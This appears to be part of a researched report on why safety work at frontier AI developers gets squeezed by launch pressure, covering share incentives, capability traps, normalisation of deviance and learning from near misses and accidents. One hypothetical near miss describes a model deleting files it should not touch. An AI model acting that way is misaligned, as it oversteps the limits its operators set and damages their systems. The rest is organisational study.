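The reason for the shortfall is less certain than the shortfall itself, but the model offers a plausible explanation. A product team can point to users and revenue when it asks for more chips, while a safety team may have only the prospect of avoiding a disaster years later. Each time managers allocated computing power, they would have had a good reason to favour the product team. Managers can easily postpone a four-year promise in this way without ever deciding to break it.

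### Shares as an incentive

Employees who own shares in their company gain when the whole company does well and lose money if a disaster ruins it. Shares could therefore reward safety in a way that a shipping bonus can't, depending on the size and likelihood of those gains and losses.

Suppose an engineer owns $1 million of shares, and a safety check would delay a launch by a month. The delay would lower the company's value by 0.5%, costing her $5,000. The check would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would halve the company's value, saving her $500 on average. Her shares therefore give her a financial reason to skip the check. If she owned ten times as many, both figures would be ten times larger, and so would her gain from skipping it. Harm to people outside the company affects the value of her shares only to the extent that the company would have to pay for it or lose business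 over it. If the accident were likely enough, or the delay cost little enough, her shares would instead give her a reason to do the check.

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. Nolan reports that its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by November 28. The company had warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

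An older result of Holmström's suggests that such a share price is a poor basis for individual engineers' pay. He showed that a measure is worth including in someone's pay only if it adds information about what that person did. A fall of hundreds of billions of dollars in market value in less than two weeks does not show how well an engineer tested a model. Shares probably matter more to the executives who decide on launches, because their choices can move the price.

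Holmström also thinks executives may still be able to sell their shares too soon. When the results of a decision take years to appear, pay should depend on information that arrives late. This applies strongly to AI, since a model's worst effects may emerge long after its launch. A stock market listing makes it easier for staff to sell early, although a company can limit this by making them hold their shares for longer.

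All of this is inferred from theory. Anthropic had been a public company for barely two weeks by early December 2026, and nobody has measured whether the listing changed how its engineers work.

### From a rival's launch to an engineer's week

Competition between companies can affect an engineer's safety work even if she never thinks about rivals. If a rival releases a better model, executives may bring forward their own launch, which leaves each team less time to finish its part. The engineer then has to choose between a feature that everyone is waiting for and a safety check that few people would notice was skipped. The feature is also easier to describe when her manager considers her for promotion, which can give her another reason to choose it.

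Older industries provide documented cases of similar pressure. Some manufacturers' potential clients ask about injury rates before signing a contract. GAO estimated that 38% of manufacturers who got such requests gave workers bonuses tied to injury rates, compared with 13% of contractors who did not get them. Clients' demands seem to have influenced what these firms paid people for, though large firms may be more likely both to get such requests and to offer bonuses. In the survey by Lipscomb and colleagues, carpenters who commented on what affects safety mentioned the speed of work most often. Some traced it to low contract bids, and one wrote that companies "need to allow more hours in the bids".

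For frontier developers, the evidence gets weaker as it moves from the company to the individual.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Competition affects safety policy | OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards; Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its implied promise to pause | Documented in company policies and statements |
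| Launch dates squeeze safety work | Robinson's account of OpenAI; interviews at other technology companies | Reported by staff; OpenAI says it slows down when necessary |
| Promotions favour launches over safety | Interviews about incentives at other technology companies | Inferred for frontier developers |
| Engineers give safety fewer hours as a result | The multitask model | Inferred; no published measurements |

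Some evidence counts against the third step. If missed Roadmap goals hurt performance reviews at Anthropic, as Karnofsky expects, at least some staff have a career reason to work on safety. The effect would depend on how many engineers have such a goal and how much it matters compared with their other goals. A developer could check its own promotion decisions to see whether engineers who spent more time on safety moved up more slowly than others with similar experience.

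Launch dates need not harm safety when the developer can check the quality of the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom noticed that contracts for commercial buildings often reward builders for finishing on time, while contracts for home renovation rarely do, even though renovation delays are common and disruptive. Their explanation is that commercial buyers can specify the quality they want and check that they got it, whereas a homeowner who paid for speed might get careless work without knowing it. An AI developer can likewise check routine tests with clear results, so it can reasonably hold engineers to a date for those. Open-ended work, such as investigating a strange result, is harder to check, and engineers given a fixed date may simply stop looking.

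## Why does preventive work lose out when deadlines press?

Preventive work loses out because cutting it raises output at once, while the damage appears months later and is hard to trace back to the cut. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model leaves out this delayed damage, so in the model an engineer who skips her safety checks on Monday is no worse off on Tuesday. But a real team that stops repairing its tests or documenting its code will work more slowly the next month and have even less time for repairs.

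This spiral is called the capability trap. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, two management researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked out the theory from studies of factories, refineries and product development teams. Nobody appears to have published a version for AI developers, so applying it to them is a reasonable guess.

### The stock and the loops

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as semiconductors, chemicals and cars. They note that output depends on how long people work and on process capability, which is how much sound work they get from each hour. A 20% longer working week may bring 20% more output, but only until the overtime ends, whereas improving capability by removing the cause of a recurring defect makes every later hour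 more productive.

In system dynamics, process capability is a stock, like the water in a leaky tank. Time spent on improvement fills the tank slowly, because people have to find the cause of a problem and then test a solution. The tank also drains as machines wear out, designs age and procedures stop matching the work. According to Repenning and Sterman, improving a simple machine takes a few months, while improving something as complicated as product development can take several years. Gains fade faster where products and staff change quickly, as they do at frontier developers.

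Managers usually want more output than they are getting. Four feedback loops shape what happens when they try to close the gap.

| Loop | What people do | What happens to output |
|---|---|---|
| Working harder | Put in longer hours and more effort | Rises at once, for as long as the effort lasts |
| Working smarter | Fix the causes of problems, train, build better tools | Rises after a delay and stays up longer |
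| Taking shortcuts | Skip maintenance, documentation or training to free time for production | Rises at once, then falls as capability drains away |
| Reinvesting | Put time saved by higher capability into further improvement, or lose improvement time as capability falls | Keeps moving in whichever direction it has started |

Working harder, working smarter and taking shortcuts are "balancing" loops, which means each one narrows the gap. Reinvesting is a "reinforcing" loop, which can run in either direction. If capability is rising, a team meets its target with time to spare, which it can spend on more improvement. If capability is falling, the team needs more hours to produce the same amount, so it takes those hours from improvement work and loses still more capability.

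Shortcuts and the reinvestment loop together create the trap. Shortcuts are tempting because capability doesn't fall as soon as people stop maintaining it. When a supervisor puts off maintenance, the machines at first run for longer and cost less. By the time they start breaking down, the team is behind schedule and has a stronger reason to put off maintenance again.

### Two programmes under one manager

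Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, compared a successful and a failed process improvement programme at an American carmaker. The same executive led both in the division that made electronic components. Repenning conducted 64 interviews with 56 people, from machine operators to executives.

The successful programme cut the time that parts spent in the factories. The executive's staff followed a sample product and found that it took 18 days to make, but was being worked on for only 0.5% of that time. Managers judged supervisors by whether they kept every machine busy, so supervisors had been stockpiling half-finished parts. Between 1988 and 1995 the division reduced the average manufacturing time from about 15 days to less than one. It also freed so much floor space that it no longer needed two of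 five planned factories.

After his promotion, the executive turned to product development and wanted a process that would deliver 50% more within two years. Engineers had to learn new design software, use project management tools and document their designs in a shared library so that others could reuse them. They still had to meet their launch dates, and one engineer said, "The only thing they shoot you for around here is missing product ..." Another said, "None of our old tasks went away, so the new workload was all increase." Early projects had the most extra work, because they had to add designs to a library that was still nearly empty.

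The engineers on these projects dropped most of the new process to meet their schedules. Several thought the process was good, but none of the engineers Repenning interviewed believed it had materially changed their job.

Repenning and Sterman attribute the difference mainly to delays. Manufacturing a product never took more than a month, so improvements showed up quickly and freed time for further improvements. Development projects took over three years, and the executive would have had to accept lower output long before he saw any benefit. Repenning and Sterman expect the trap to be most likely where improvements take a long time to show results, many other things change in the meantime and people have little spare time.

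Frontier developers probably meet the last two conditions. How soon an improvement brings a benefit depends on the work. A better automated test can save time within days, while stronger protection for model weights may never have a visible benefit.

Repenning and Sterman acknowledge that their comparison has limits. It covers two programmes at one company, and the people they interviewed already knew how each had turned out. They also had little hard data on product development, partly because the projects took so long. The contrast is still useful because the same person led both programmes, so his leadership alone can't easily explain why only one worked.

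### Why managers blame their staff

When a team misses its target, its manager must decide whether to blame the people or the process. She can see the people, but the problem may come from maintenance they skipped a year ago. Psychologists have found that people tend to explain others' behavior by their character and overlook their circumstances, which is called the fundamental attribution error. A manager who makes this error will push her staff to try harder, and the early results will make her seem right.

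In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager needs the equivalent of six more hours of production a week from each worker. She thinks they are slacking, so she pressures them. They find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by cutting training and improvement work. She sees output rise by six hours' worth and concludes that they had been wasting six hours a week, three times the true figure. When their capability later declines and output drops, she assumes they are slacking again.

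Staff often make the mistake harder to correct by hiding delays and shortcuts. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each of them hid delays, hoping someone else would have to admit to one first. When managers discover hidden shortcuts, they trust their staff less and watch them more closely. One manager had to phone his boss every hour until a faulty prototype worked, although his team was already working around the clock. Another company appointed "compliance managers" whose only job was to make engineers follow its new development process.

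An AI developer could easily make the same mistake with safety work. Suppose engineers keep submitting incomplete records with the models they hand over for testing. A manager who thinks they are careless will add a form and a reminder. But if the records are incomplete because the logging tools are broken and nobody has had time to fix them, the form takes up time the engineers need for the repair. They will probably fill it in badly, and the manager will see that as more carelessness.

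Some staff are careless, and Repenning and Sterman don't measure how often managers wrongly blame carelessness. A manager can check by looking at where the extra hours came from. If output went up while training and repairs continued as before, people probably worked harder. She will get honest records of those hours only if staff don't expect her to punish them for what the records show.

Companies that depend on last-minute rescues reward the people who carry them out, and over time some of them become senior managers who value the same qualities in others. Repenning and Sterman's article takes its title from an engineer at a car company, who remarked that nobody gets credit for fixing problems that never happened.

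### A worked example

A small model shows how long the delay can hide the damage. All its numbers are invented. Let C be a team's process capability, measured as the units of work it would finish each month if it spent all its time on production. Let i be the share of time it spends on improvement. Its monthly output P is then

P = C(1 − i)

and its capability changes at the rate

dC/dt = 25i − C/20

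where t is time in months. A team that did nothing but improvement would add 25 units of capability a month, and capability drains away at a twentieth of its current level each month. At i = 0.20 the team adds 5 units a month. If C is 100, it also loses 5, so capability holds steady and output is 80.

Suppose a launch is approaching and the manager cuts improvement to 5% of the team's time. Output jumps to 95. Capability then falls towards 25, following C = 25 + 75e^(−t/20), with t in months, and output drops below its old level of 80 after about 4.7 months. If the manager never reverses the cut, output ends up near 24. Raising improvement to 30% instead lowers output to 70 at first, but output passes 80 after about 6.7 months and eventually reaches 105.

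A manager judged on six months' total output would benefit from cutting improvement work. Her team would produce about 512 units in that time, compared with 480 if she had changed nothing and 449 if she had raised improvement work to 30%. The extra output from the cut is gone after about ten months, while the team that invested more needs over 14 months to make up its initial loss. If managers change jobs every year, the one who made the cut may leave with a good record, and her successor will have to explain the decline.

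Suppose the company then requires a course that takes 5% of everyone's time. The team still spends 80% of its time on production, so the time left for improvement falls from 20% to 15%. If the course teaches nothing that lasts, capability eventually declines to 75 and output to 60, a quarter less than before. The team loses nothing if an hour of the course builds as much capability as an hour of the improvement work it replaces.

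The loss is so large because the team took the time for the useless course from improvement rather than production. If it had taken the time from production, output would have dropped to 75 and stayed there. That would be much better in the long run, but the manager would see the drop in the first month. Taking the time from improvement doesn't lower output that month, so a manager with a deadline will probably choose to do that.

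An unchanged output target makes matters worse. Suppose the manager insists on 80 units a month after the useless course begins. As capability falls, the team needs a larger share of its time, 80/C, to produce them. The course takes 5%, which leaves i = 0.95 − 80/C for improvement. This share starts at 15% and reaches zero after nearly seven months. Until then the team meets its target every month, so anyone who looks only at output will think nothing is wrong. After that, the team has no improvement time left to take, and output falls by about 5% a month.

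| What the team does | Output at once | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps improvement at 20% | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Cuts improvement to 5% | 95 | 77 | 63 | 45 | 24 |
| Raises improvement to 30% | 70 | 79 | 86 | 94 | 105 |
| Takes a useless course, keeps production hours fixed | 80 | 75 | 71 | 66 | 60 |
| Takes a useless course, keeps a target of 80 | 80 | 80 | 62 | 34 | 0 |

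The example is realistic only in its early months. In a real company, managers would lower the target, hire people or cancel the course long before output fell to zero.

The imaginary team is also unusually fragile because it starts with a capability of exactly 100, the minimum it needs to meet its target of 80 and still maintain itself. The useless course raises that minimum to about 109. A team that started at 120 could take the same course, meet the same target and still have time left to improve.

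Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson (2014), in *Making the Numbers?*, found a threshold of this kind in a more careful model, in which capability also grows with investment and erodes with time. They wanted to explain why companies often cut long-term spending to meet their earnings targets without apparent harm. In one survey they cite, 78% of managers admitted to giving up some long-term value for smoother earnings. In their model, a company well above its threshold can recover from such cuts, but the same cuts may start a self-reinforcing decline in a company close to its threshold. One rushed launch therefore need not do lasting damage to an AI developer, but a developer that has rushed several in a row may be much less able to recover from another.

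### Getting out of the trap

A 1991 study at the chemical company Du Pont found that the company spent 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, but its plants ran 10–15% less. Repenning and Sterman explain this as a capability trap. When managers in the industry had to cut costs, they couldn't skip repairs to broken equipment, so they cut planned maintenance. More equipment then broke, and repairs took up the time mechanics had left for prevention.

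A team at Du Pont built a system dynamics model of the problem and turned it into a role-playing game. Players who kept cutting planned maintenance did well for a while, then had more breakdowns and higher costs. Those who invested in it did badly before improving. About 1,200 people had taken part by the end of 1992. At plants that adopted the new approach by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while at 23 comparable plants that did not, they rose by 7%. Company-wide job cuts later took people away from the programme and limited its spread.

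BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, began using the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% during the first six months, which managers tolerated because they had seen the same thing happen in the game. Over the following years, the average time between pump failures increased from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents and lost hours fell by three quarters. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 on a change its members had known how to make for eight years. It stopped the refinery from burning off butane and saved $1.5 million a year.

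These results are impressive but not conclusive. Nobody assigned plants to the programme at random, and the plants that adopted it early may have had better managers. Most of the Lima figures come from conference presentations about the programme. BP also announced in 1996 that it would close the Lima refinery, which another company bought in 1998, and the people who stayed may have worked unusually hard to save it.

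Those first six months would be the hardest part for an AI developer to copy. Its executives would have to accept slower launches while rivals carried on, without knowing how long the slowdown would last. They would also have to let teams keep the time they later saved. If executives raised a team's target because it had become more productive, they would take away the time it needed to keep improving.

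### How far the evidence reaches

Landry and Sterman, in *The Capability Trap* (2017), looked for the same pattern in public transport, foster care, health care, prisons and schools. Their best example is the Washington, DC, metro. A former general manager recalled that when he arranged safety training, two thirds of the people didn't come, because "their managers felt they were needed for something more important". In January 2015 a passenger died from smoke in a tunnel. That year, federal inspectors found that the metro had missed or fallen behind on planned maintenance, and that dust and grime had built up in its ventilation shafts. After another fire in March 2016, a new general manager closed the whole system for 29 hours. He then started a programme to do three years' worth of maintenance in about one, which caused long disruptions for passengers.

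The metro fits the theory well, but other spirals could produce a similar decline. For example, bad service drives passengers away, and the lost fares leave less money for repairs even if nobody is cutting corners to meet a target. Landry and Sterman warn that not every "death spiral" is a capability trap, and they offer their cases as hypotheses for others to test.

Some of the cases show how hard that testing would be. The United States spends a larger share of its national income on preventive care than any other country in Landry and Sterman's comparison except Canada, though a health system caught in the trap might be expected to spend little on it. They answer that health also depends on social spending, on which the United States spends comparatively little, and that this strengthens their case. They may be right about health. But if researchers can expand what counts as part of the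 system whenever the evidence contradicts the theory, it is unclear what evidence would count against the theory.

Research on software is closer to the work of AI developers. In *Dynamics of Platform-based Product Development*, Rahmandad uses 70 interviews and company records to describe two products at a large technology company, which he calls Alpha and Beta. Beta's releases were good and usually on time. Alpha started well but later had delays and faults, and its developers had little time to review code or plan in detail.

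Rahmandad built a simulation to show how a temporary rise in demand could leave a team permanently behind. The simulated team releases six new features a month. When demand rises to ten for four months, the team speeds up, clears the backlog and returns to normal. If demand rises to 13 for four months instead, the team never recovers, even after demand drops back to six. Under moderate pressure people get more done, but past a certain point they make so many mistakes that correcting them takes more time than the faster pace saves.

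*Capability erosion dynamics* (Rahmandad and Repenning, 2016), a later paper on the theory, explains how sensible managers can push a team past that point. They look for the best workload by trial and error, adding a little more each time output rises. Rahmandad's earlier paper explains that the warning comes late because customers find many of the faults only after a release, and the same organisation then has to fix them while it works on the next one. Rahmandad and Repenning call this pattern the adaptation trap. An AI developer that shortens its safety testing a little with each launch, and sees no harm each time, could go too far in the same way.

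Any of this would be difficult to turn into a forecast for a particular company. Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson note that firms can't easily measure their capability or predict its effects, and the answers depend heavily on numbers that nobody knows. In the worked example, capability lasts 20 months on average. If it lasted 40 months and the team still needed to spend 20% of its time maintaining it, cutting that to 5% would raise output for about 9.5 months instead of 4.7. Landry and Sterman add that for many kinds of organisation, there is no strong research on how deep or long the initial drop would be if they tried to escape the trap.

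A developer could use its own records to roughly estimate how much time better tools save. It could track how many hours engineers need for a standard job, such as connecting a training run to the monitoring system, and compare this with the time they spent improving their tools in earlier months. But models and tools change so quickly that it would be hard to tell which change had affected the hours.

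The reinvestment loop rewards prevention that saves the team time, such as reliable tests, complete logs and clear documentation. Checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon protects people outside the company but doesn't speed up next month's engineering. The capability trap can explain why the tools for such checks fall into disrepair, but it gives no reason to expect that a company with spare time will spend it on the checks.

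### AI coding agents and the time they save

AI coding agents, which write and change software on instruction, could ease the problem. If an agent can write in an hour a feature that used to take a day, engineers should have more time for prevention. Agents can also do some of the preventive work. The carmaker's engineers skipped documentation because it took hours away from their designs, and an agent can draft it in minutes.

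Whether agents free up engineers' time depends on whether the company raises its targets. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that engineers spend 60% of their time writing code, 20% reviewing it and 20% on prevention. Agents then halve the writing time per change but leave the review time unchanged. If the company wants the same number of changes as before, writing takes 30% and reviewing 20%, which leaves 50% for prevention. If it wants twice as many, writing takes 60% and reviewing 40%, which leaves no time for prevention. Review is then the bottleneck, and engineers who are short of time will be tempted to skim the code they review.

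In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied how AI coding tools affect engineers' attention to security. They interviewed 15 professional software engineers between November 2025 and January 2026, then watched 14 of them code with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers could choose between adding a feature, setting up a new project and fixing a bug. None of the tasks mentioned security, but each raised a security problem that a careful engineer might notice.

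The engineers had discussed security in interviews just before coding, and many had described specific risks. But hardly any mentioned security in their first instructions to the AI. Bappy and colleagues mostly report that none of the 14 did, though in one passage they say 12 didn't. Only two engineers caught security problems that the task hadn't pointed out. One noticed that the AI's code would let any user edit another user's profile. The other asked the AI, once it had finished, whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included a kind of attack he hadn't considered.

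Bappy and colleagues conclude that security thinking has moved from writing code to reviewing it, where it competes with time pressure. One engineer admitted he had become lazy with AI tools and no longer read the code line by line. Another said executives were pushing AI without understanding the risks. If this pattern is general, companies are relying more on review just as the amount of code to review is growing.

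The study is too small to show that its findings generalize. It had no comparison group working without AI, and engineers often neglected security before these tools existed. The stakes were also low. One participant said he was satisfied with his result for the study but wouldn't be in his real job. No participant was identified as working at a frontier developer, and models newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro may add more protections without being asked. Years of experience did not predict who caught the problems, but with only two successes, any pattern would have been hard to find.

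Asking the second engineer's question is still a form of prevention that takes little effort. A company could have an agent ask it after every change, so nobody would have to remember to. Agents can take over much of the review work this way, but people would still have to look for faults that nobody had thought to ask about, and they have little time for that when their target counts only finished changes.

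Bappy and colleagues did not measure the hours engineers spent on review or prevention, so their study can't show whether agents leave more time for safety overall. A developer could find out by comparing how its engineers divided their time before and after they started using agents. It should also count the faults that reviewers missed, since a fall in review hours could mean that the tools had improved or that people had stopped reading.

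## Do organisations learn from near misses and accidents?

Organisations often change after a serious accident, although the lessons tend to fade. They learn less from near misses, because people easily mistake a near miss for a success. A team that skims its code reviews before a launch and has no trouble afterwards may conclude that careful reviews are unnecessary, when it was only lucky. Most of the evidence comes from spaceflight, aviation, hospitals and drug companies, but several AI developers also had accidents in 2026 that they could learn from.

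### Drift toward the boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained how an organisation can become dangerous without anyone deciding to take more risk. He pictured work as moving around within three boundaries: the points at which the company goes out of business, the workload becomes unacceptable, and the work is no longer safe. Managers push for efficiency, which moves the work away from the economic boundary, and staff try to save effort, which moves it away from the workload boundary. Both pressures move it toward the safety boundary.

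People also vary how they work from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. They tend to keep the variations that save time or money, so their practices gradually drift.

The safety boundary is also the hardest to see. A company knows when it is losing money, and staff know when they are exhausted, but a system with several layers of protection keeps running after one layer fails. Rasmussen expects these layers to decay when pressure to cut costs dominates. Whether one person's shortcut is safe then depends on shortcuts that people elsewhere have taken.

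He gives the example of the ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Staff who dealt separately with the ship's design, cargo, passengers and schedule had each tried to save money, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. The same could happen at an AI developer if the testing and monitoring teams each cut back because they trusted the other's work.

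A safety campaign can counter the drift only while the campaign lasts. Rasmussen also doubted that wider safety margins would last, because people adapt to them and use up the extra room. He preferred to show staff where the boundary lies and let them practise working near it. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the drift he described. His model has no units, though, so a company can't use it to calculate how close it is to an accident.

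### Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of drift the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from safety norms as normal because nothing bad has followed. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to reach them. When engineers found that gas had eroded some of the rings, they studied the damage and judged it acceptable. The shuttle kept returning safely, so they came to expect the damage.

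Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, warned against launching Challenger in the cold. Managers overruled them on January 27, 1986, and the next morning the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, stress that the burden of proof had shifted. NASA had once required engineers to prove that a flight was safe, but after repeated delays, anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to prove that it was unsafe.

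Vaughan concluded that managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, because they had learned from years of official decisions to see the damage as an acceptable risk. She rejected the idea that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. If she is right, hiring people with good intentions doesn't protect a company from coming to accept risks in this way.

The shuttle's first 24 flights lost no crew, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If every flight had carried a 1-in-25 risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights would still have been (24/25)^24, or about 38%.

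The presidential commission on the accident found that engineers and managers had also misread the damage. On the eve of the launch, they compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged seals and saw no clear pattern. Including the flights without damage would have shown that all four of the coldest launches had damaged seals, compared with only three of the 20 warmer ones.

Boeing drifted in a similar way under commercial pressure when it developed the 737 MAX. After Airbus announced an updated jet, Boeing modified an old design instead of developing a new one because this was faster and spared airlines costly simulator training. Larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations, but Boeing then gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each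 change acceptable. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing cited the system's good record on a military tanker, although the new version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about.

Faulty sensor data caused MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, to push down the nose of a Lion Air jet in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines jet in March 2019. Both jets crashed, killing 346 people in total. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, a figure later revealed at a congressional hearing. The FAA still let the plane fly while Boeing worked on the software. Companies and regulators may keep a product in use even after a fatal accident when withdrawing it is expensive and a fix seems close.

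### How people judge a near miss

Experiments have found the same error in individuals. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a manager whose project ended, by chance, in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and significantly higher than the one who failed.

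In further studies, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't know about them. They felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Someone can therefore state the probability of an accident correctly and still act as if the danger were lower. An AI developer that checks only whether its engineers can state the risks correctly would not notice that they were taking more risk.

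How a near miss is described also affects how people respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who saw near misses as disasters that did not occur underestimated later dangers and made riskier decisions. AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, from an association of workplace health specialists, distinguishes "resilient" near misses, in which good work seems to have prevented the accident, from "vulnerable" ones, in which luck did. Hearing about resilient near misses substantially reduced people's precautions, while hearing about vulnerable ones left people about as cautious as if they had heard of no near miss.

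This finding suggests that honest accounts of close calls may not make staff more careful, and it gives developers good reason to word those accounts carefully. Suppose an engineer happens to open a log and notices that a model has been deleting files it should not touch. Colleagues who read "our checks caught the problem" would probably become less careful, while those who read "nobody was due to read this log" would not.

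Leaders seem to affect whether people recognise near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes a study of problems recorded during uncrewed NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. Staff were more likely to recognise near misses when leaders emphasised safety over other goals and stressed the importance of the project. The study covers real missions, which partly makes up for the artificiality of the experiments, but other things at NASA may have changed along with its leaders' priorities.

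NASA was recording few near misses when the space shuttle Columbia launched in January 2003. Foam debris had struck shuttles on at least seven earlier launches without causing a disaster. On this launch, a piece of foam damaged Columbia so badly that it broke apart on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven.

### Learning from very few events

Chris Argyris, who studied how organisations learn, distinguished two ways of responding to an error. In single-loop learning, people correct the error but keep the goals and assumptions behind it, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold. In double-loop learning, they also question those goals and assumptions, like someone who asks whether the thermostat should be set to 20 degrees.

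Suppose an AI developer launches a model and then discovers that one of its safety tests never ran. Repairing the test software would be single-loop learning. Asking why the people who approved the launch accepted a missing result would be double-loop learning. That question would be more uncomfortable, because the answer might be that executives had refused to postpone the launch. Argyris thought that organisations tended to avoid such questions because they threaten the people in charge. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide from a European association of safety specialists, lists analyses that stop at direct causes as a symptom of failure to learn.

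Disasters are also too rare for an organisation to wait for enough of them to calculate an average. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes how an organisation can instead study each event in more detail, collect interpretations from people who saw it differently, and imagine how things might have gone. A near collision between two planes, for example, lets investigators explore a crash that never happened. The paper points out that such an event is ambiguous, because it is evidence both that a collision could happen and that the pilots could avoid one. Dillon and Tinsley's participants mostly drew the second, more comforting conclusion.

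Having few incidents can also leave an organisation out of practice. *Learning from organizational incidents* (Huber, 2009) describes a chemical company that had almost no recent incidents but was poorly prepared for future risks and even for many well-known daily problems. Staff often sacrificed safety to meet urgent production goals, and what they learned from incidents stayed within small units.

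### A model of incident reporting

Cooke and Rohleder (2006), in *Learning from incidents*, used system dynamics to examine how reporting minor incidents might prevent disasters. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, had already set out the equations for such a model and applied it to the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia. An explosion there killed 26 miners in May 1992, after a series of serious incidents.

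The central stock in Cooke's model is "lessons learned", which grows as incidents are investigated and shrinks as lessons are forgotten. Two feedback loops maintain it. In one, losses above an acceptable level prompt better investigations, which lead to more lessons, more repairs and less severe incidents, so losses fall again. In the other, good investigations strengthen managers' commitment to safety. Workers see this and report more incidents, which gives investigators more incidents to learn from.

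The second loop can also run in reverse. At the simulated mine without incident learning, losses fell at first, which misled managers into thinking things were improving. They prioritised production, their commitment to safety declined, and incidents became more frequent until an explosion was inevitable. When Cooke added incident learning to the simulation, losses fell sharply and stayed low, and even weak incident learning did better than none.

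A simplified version of his equations shows why he thinks many small incidents can be better than a few. Let L be the stock of lessons, N the number of incidents a week, q the amount people learn from each incident, and f the share of lessons they forget each week. Then

dL/dt = Nq − fL

and the stock settles at L = Nq/f. Cooke assumes that incidents become less severe as lessons accumulate, so let the severity of each incident be k/L, where k is a constant. The weekly losses are the number of incidents multiplied by their severity:

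N × k/L = kf/q

In Cooke's model, total losses in the long run depend on how much people learn from each incident and how fast they forget, not on the number of incidents. Cooke sets the forgetting rate at 0.1 per week, so in 50 weeks without an incident the organisation would forget more than 99% of its lessons, and the next incident could be very severe.

The table below uses that value of f and sets k at 10.

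| Situation | Incidents a week | Reports a week | Lessons held | Severity of each incident | Losses a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff report everything | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Half as many incidents happen | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Staff hide half the incidents | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| People forget twice as fast | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

A manager who saw only the number of reports couldn't tell the second row from the third. Reports have halved in both, but losses are twice as high when staff hide incidents.

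Cooke's model exaggerates the value of incidents because it assumes that people learn only from them, and that repairs make incidents milder but don't directly prevent any. Companies can learn from drills, tests and other firms' accidents too. Cooke also assumes that investigators never run out of time, although he warns that too many reports could overwhelm a real system. His simulations explain how reporting could help but don't establish that it does, and he acknowledges that there was little or no evidence on whether reporting systems make a difference in practice.

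### Why better teams can report more errors

In a 1996 study of eight units in two hospitals, the management researcher Amy Edmondson found that better-led units tended to record higher rates of drug errors, although she had expected the best-led teams to make the fewest. Recorded rates differed about tenfold between units. Interviews suggested that nurses in the better-led units felt able to discuss mistakes, while nurses elsewhere feared blame and kept quiet. Edmondson's later work made the term "psychological safety" well known, meaning a shared belief in a team that members can admit errors or object without being punished.

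Eight units are too few to establish a general rule, and nobody could count the errors that staff had hidden. But the finding fits what happened at Buffalo General Hospital. According to Cooke, a new reporting system there led to 20% more reported incidents with no change in losses. At an AI developer, a rise in reports after a training course could likewise be good news. Planting faults would help the company check whether it was, because it would know how many there were to report.

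### Rocket launches

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit, an industry where failures are hard to hide. They found that organisations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that the knowledge lasted longer. Desai said that knowledge from success was "often fleeting", while knowledge from failure "stuck around for years" (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

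Desai compared two shuttle flights that had much the same physical problem, though only the second counted as a failure. In October 2002, a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to follow up. When foam destroyed Columbia three months later, NASA suspended flights, and an investigation recommended 29 changes. Investigators went through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews, according to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business.

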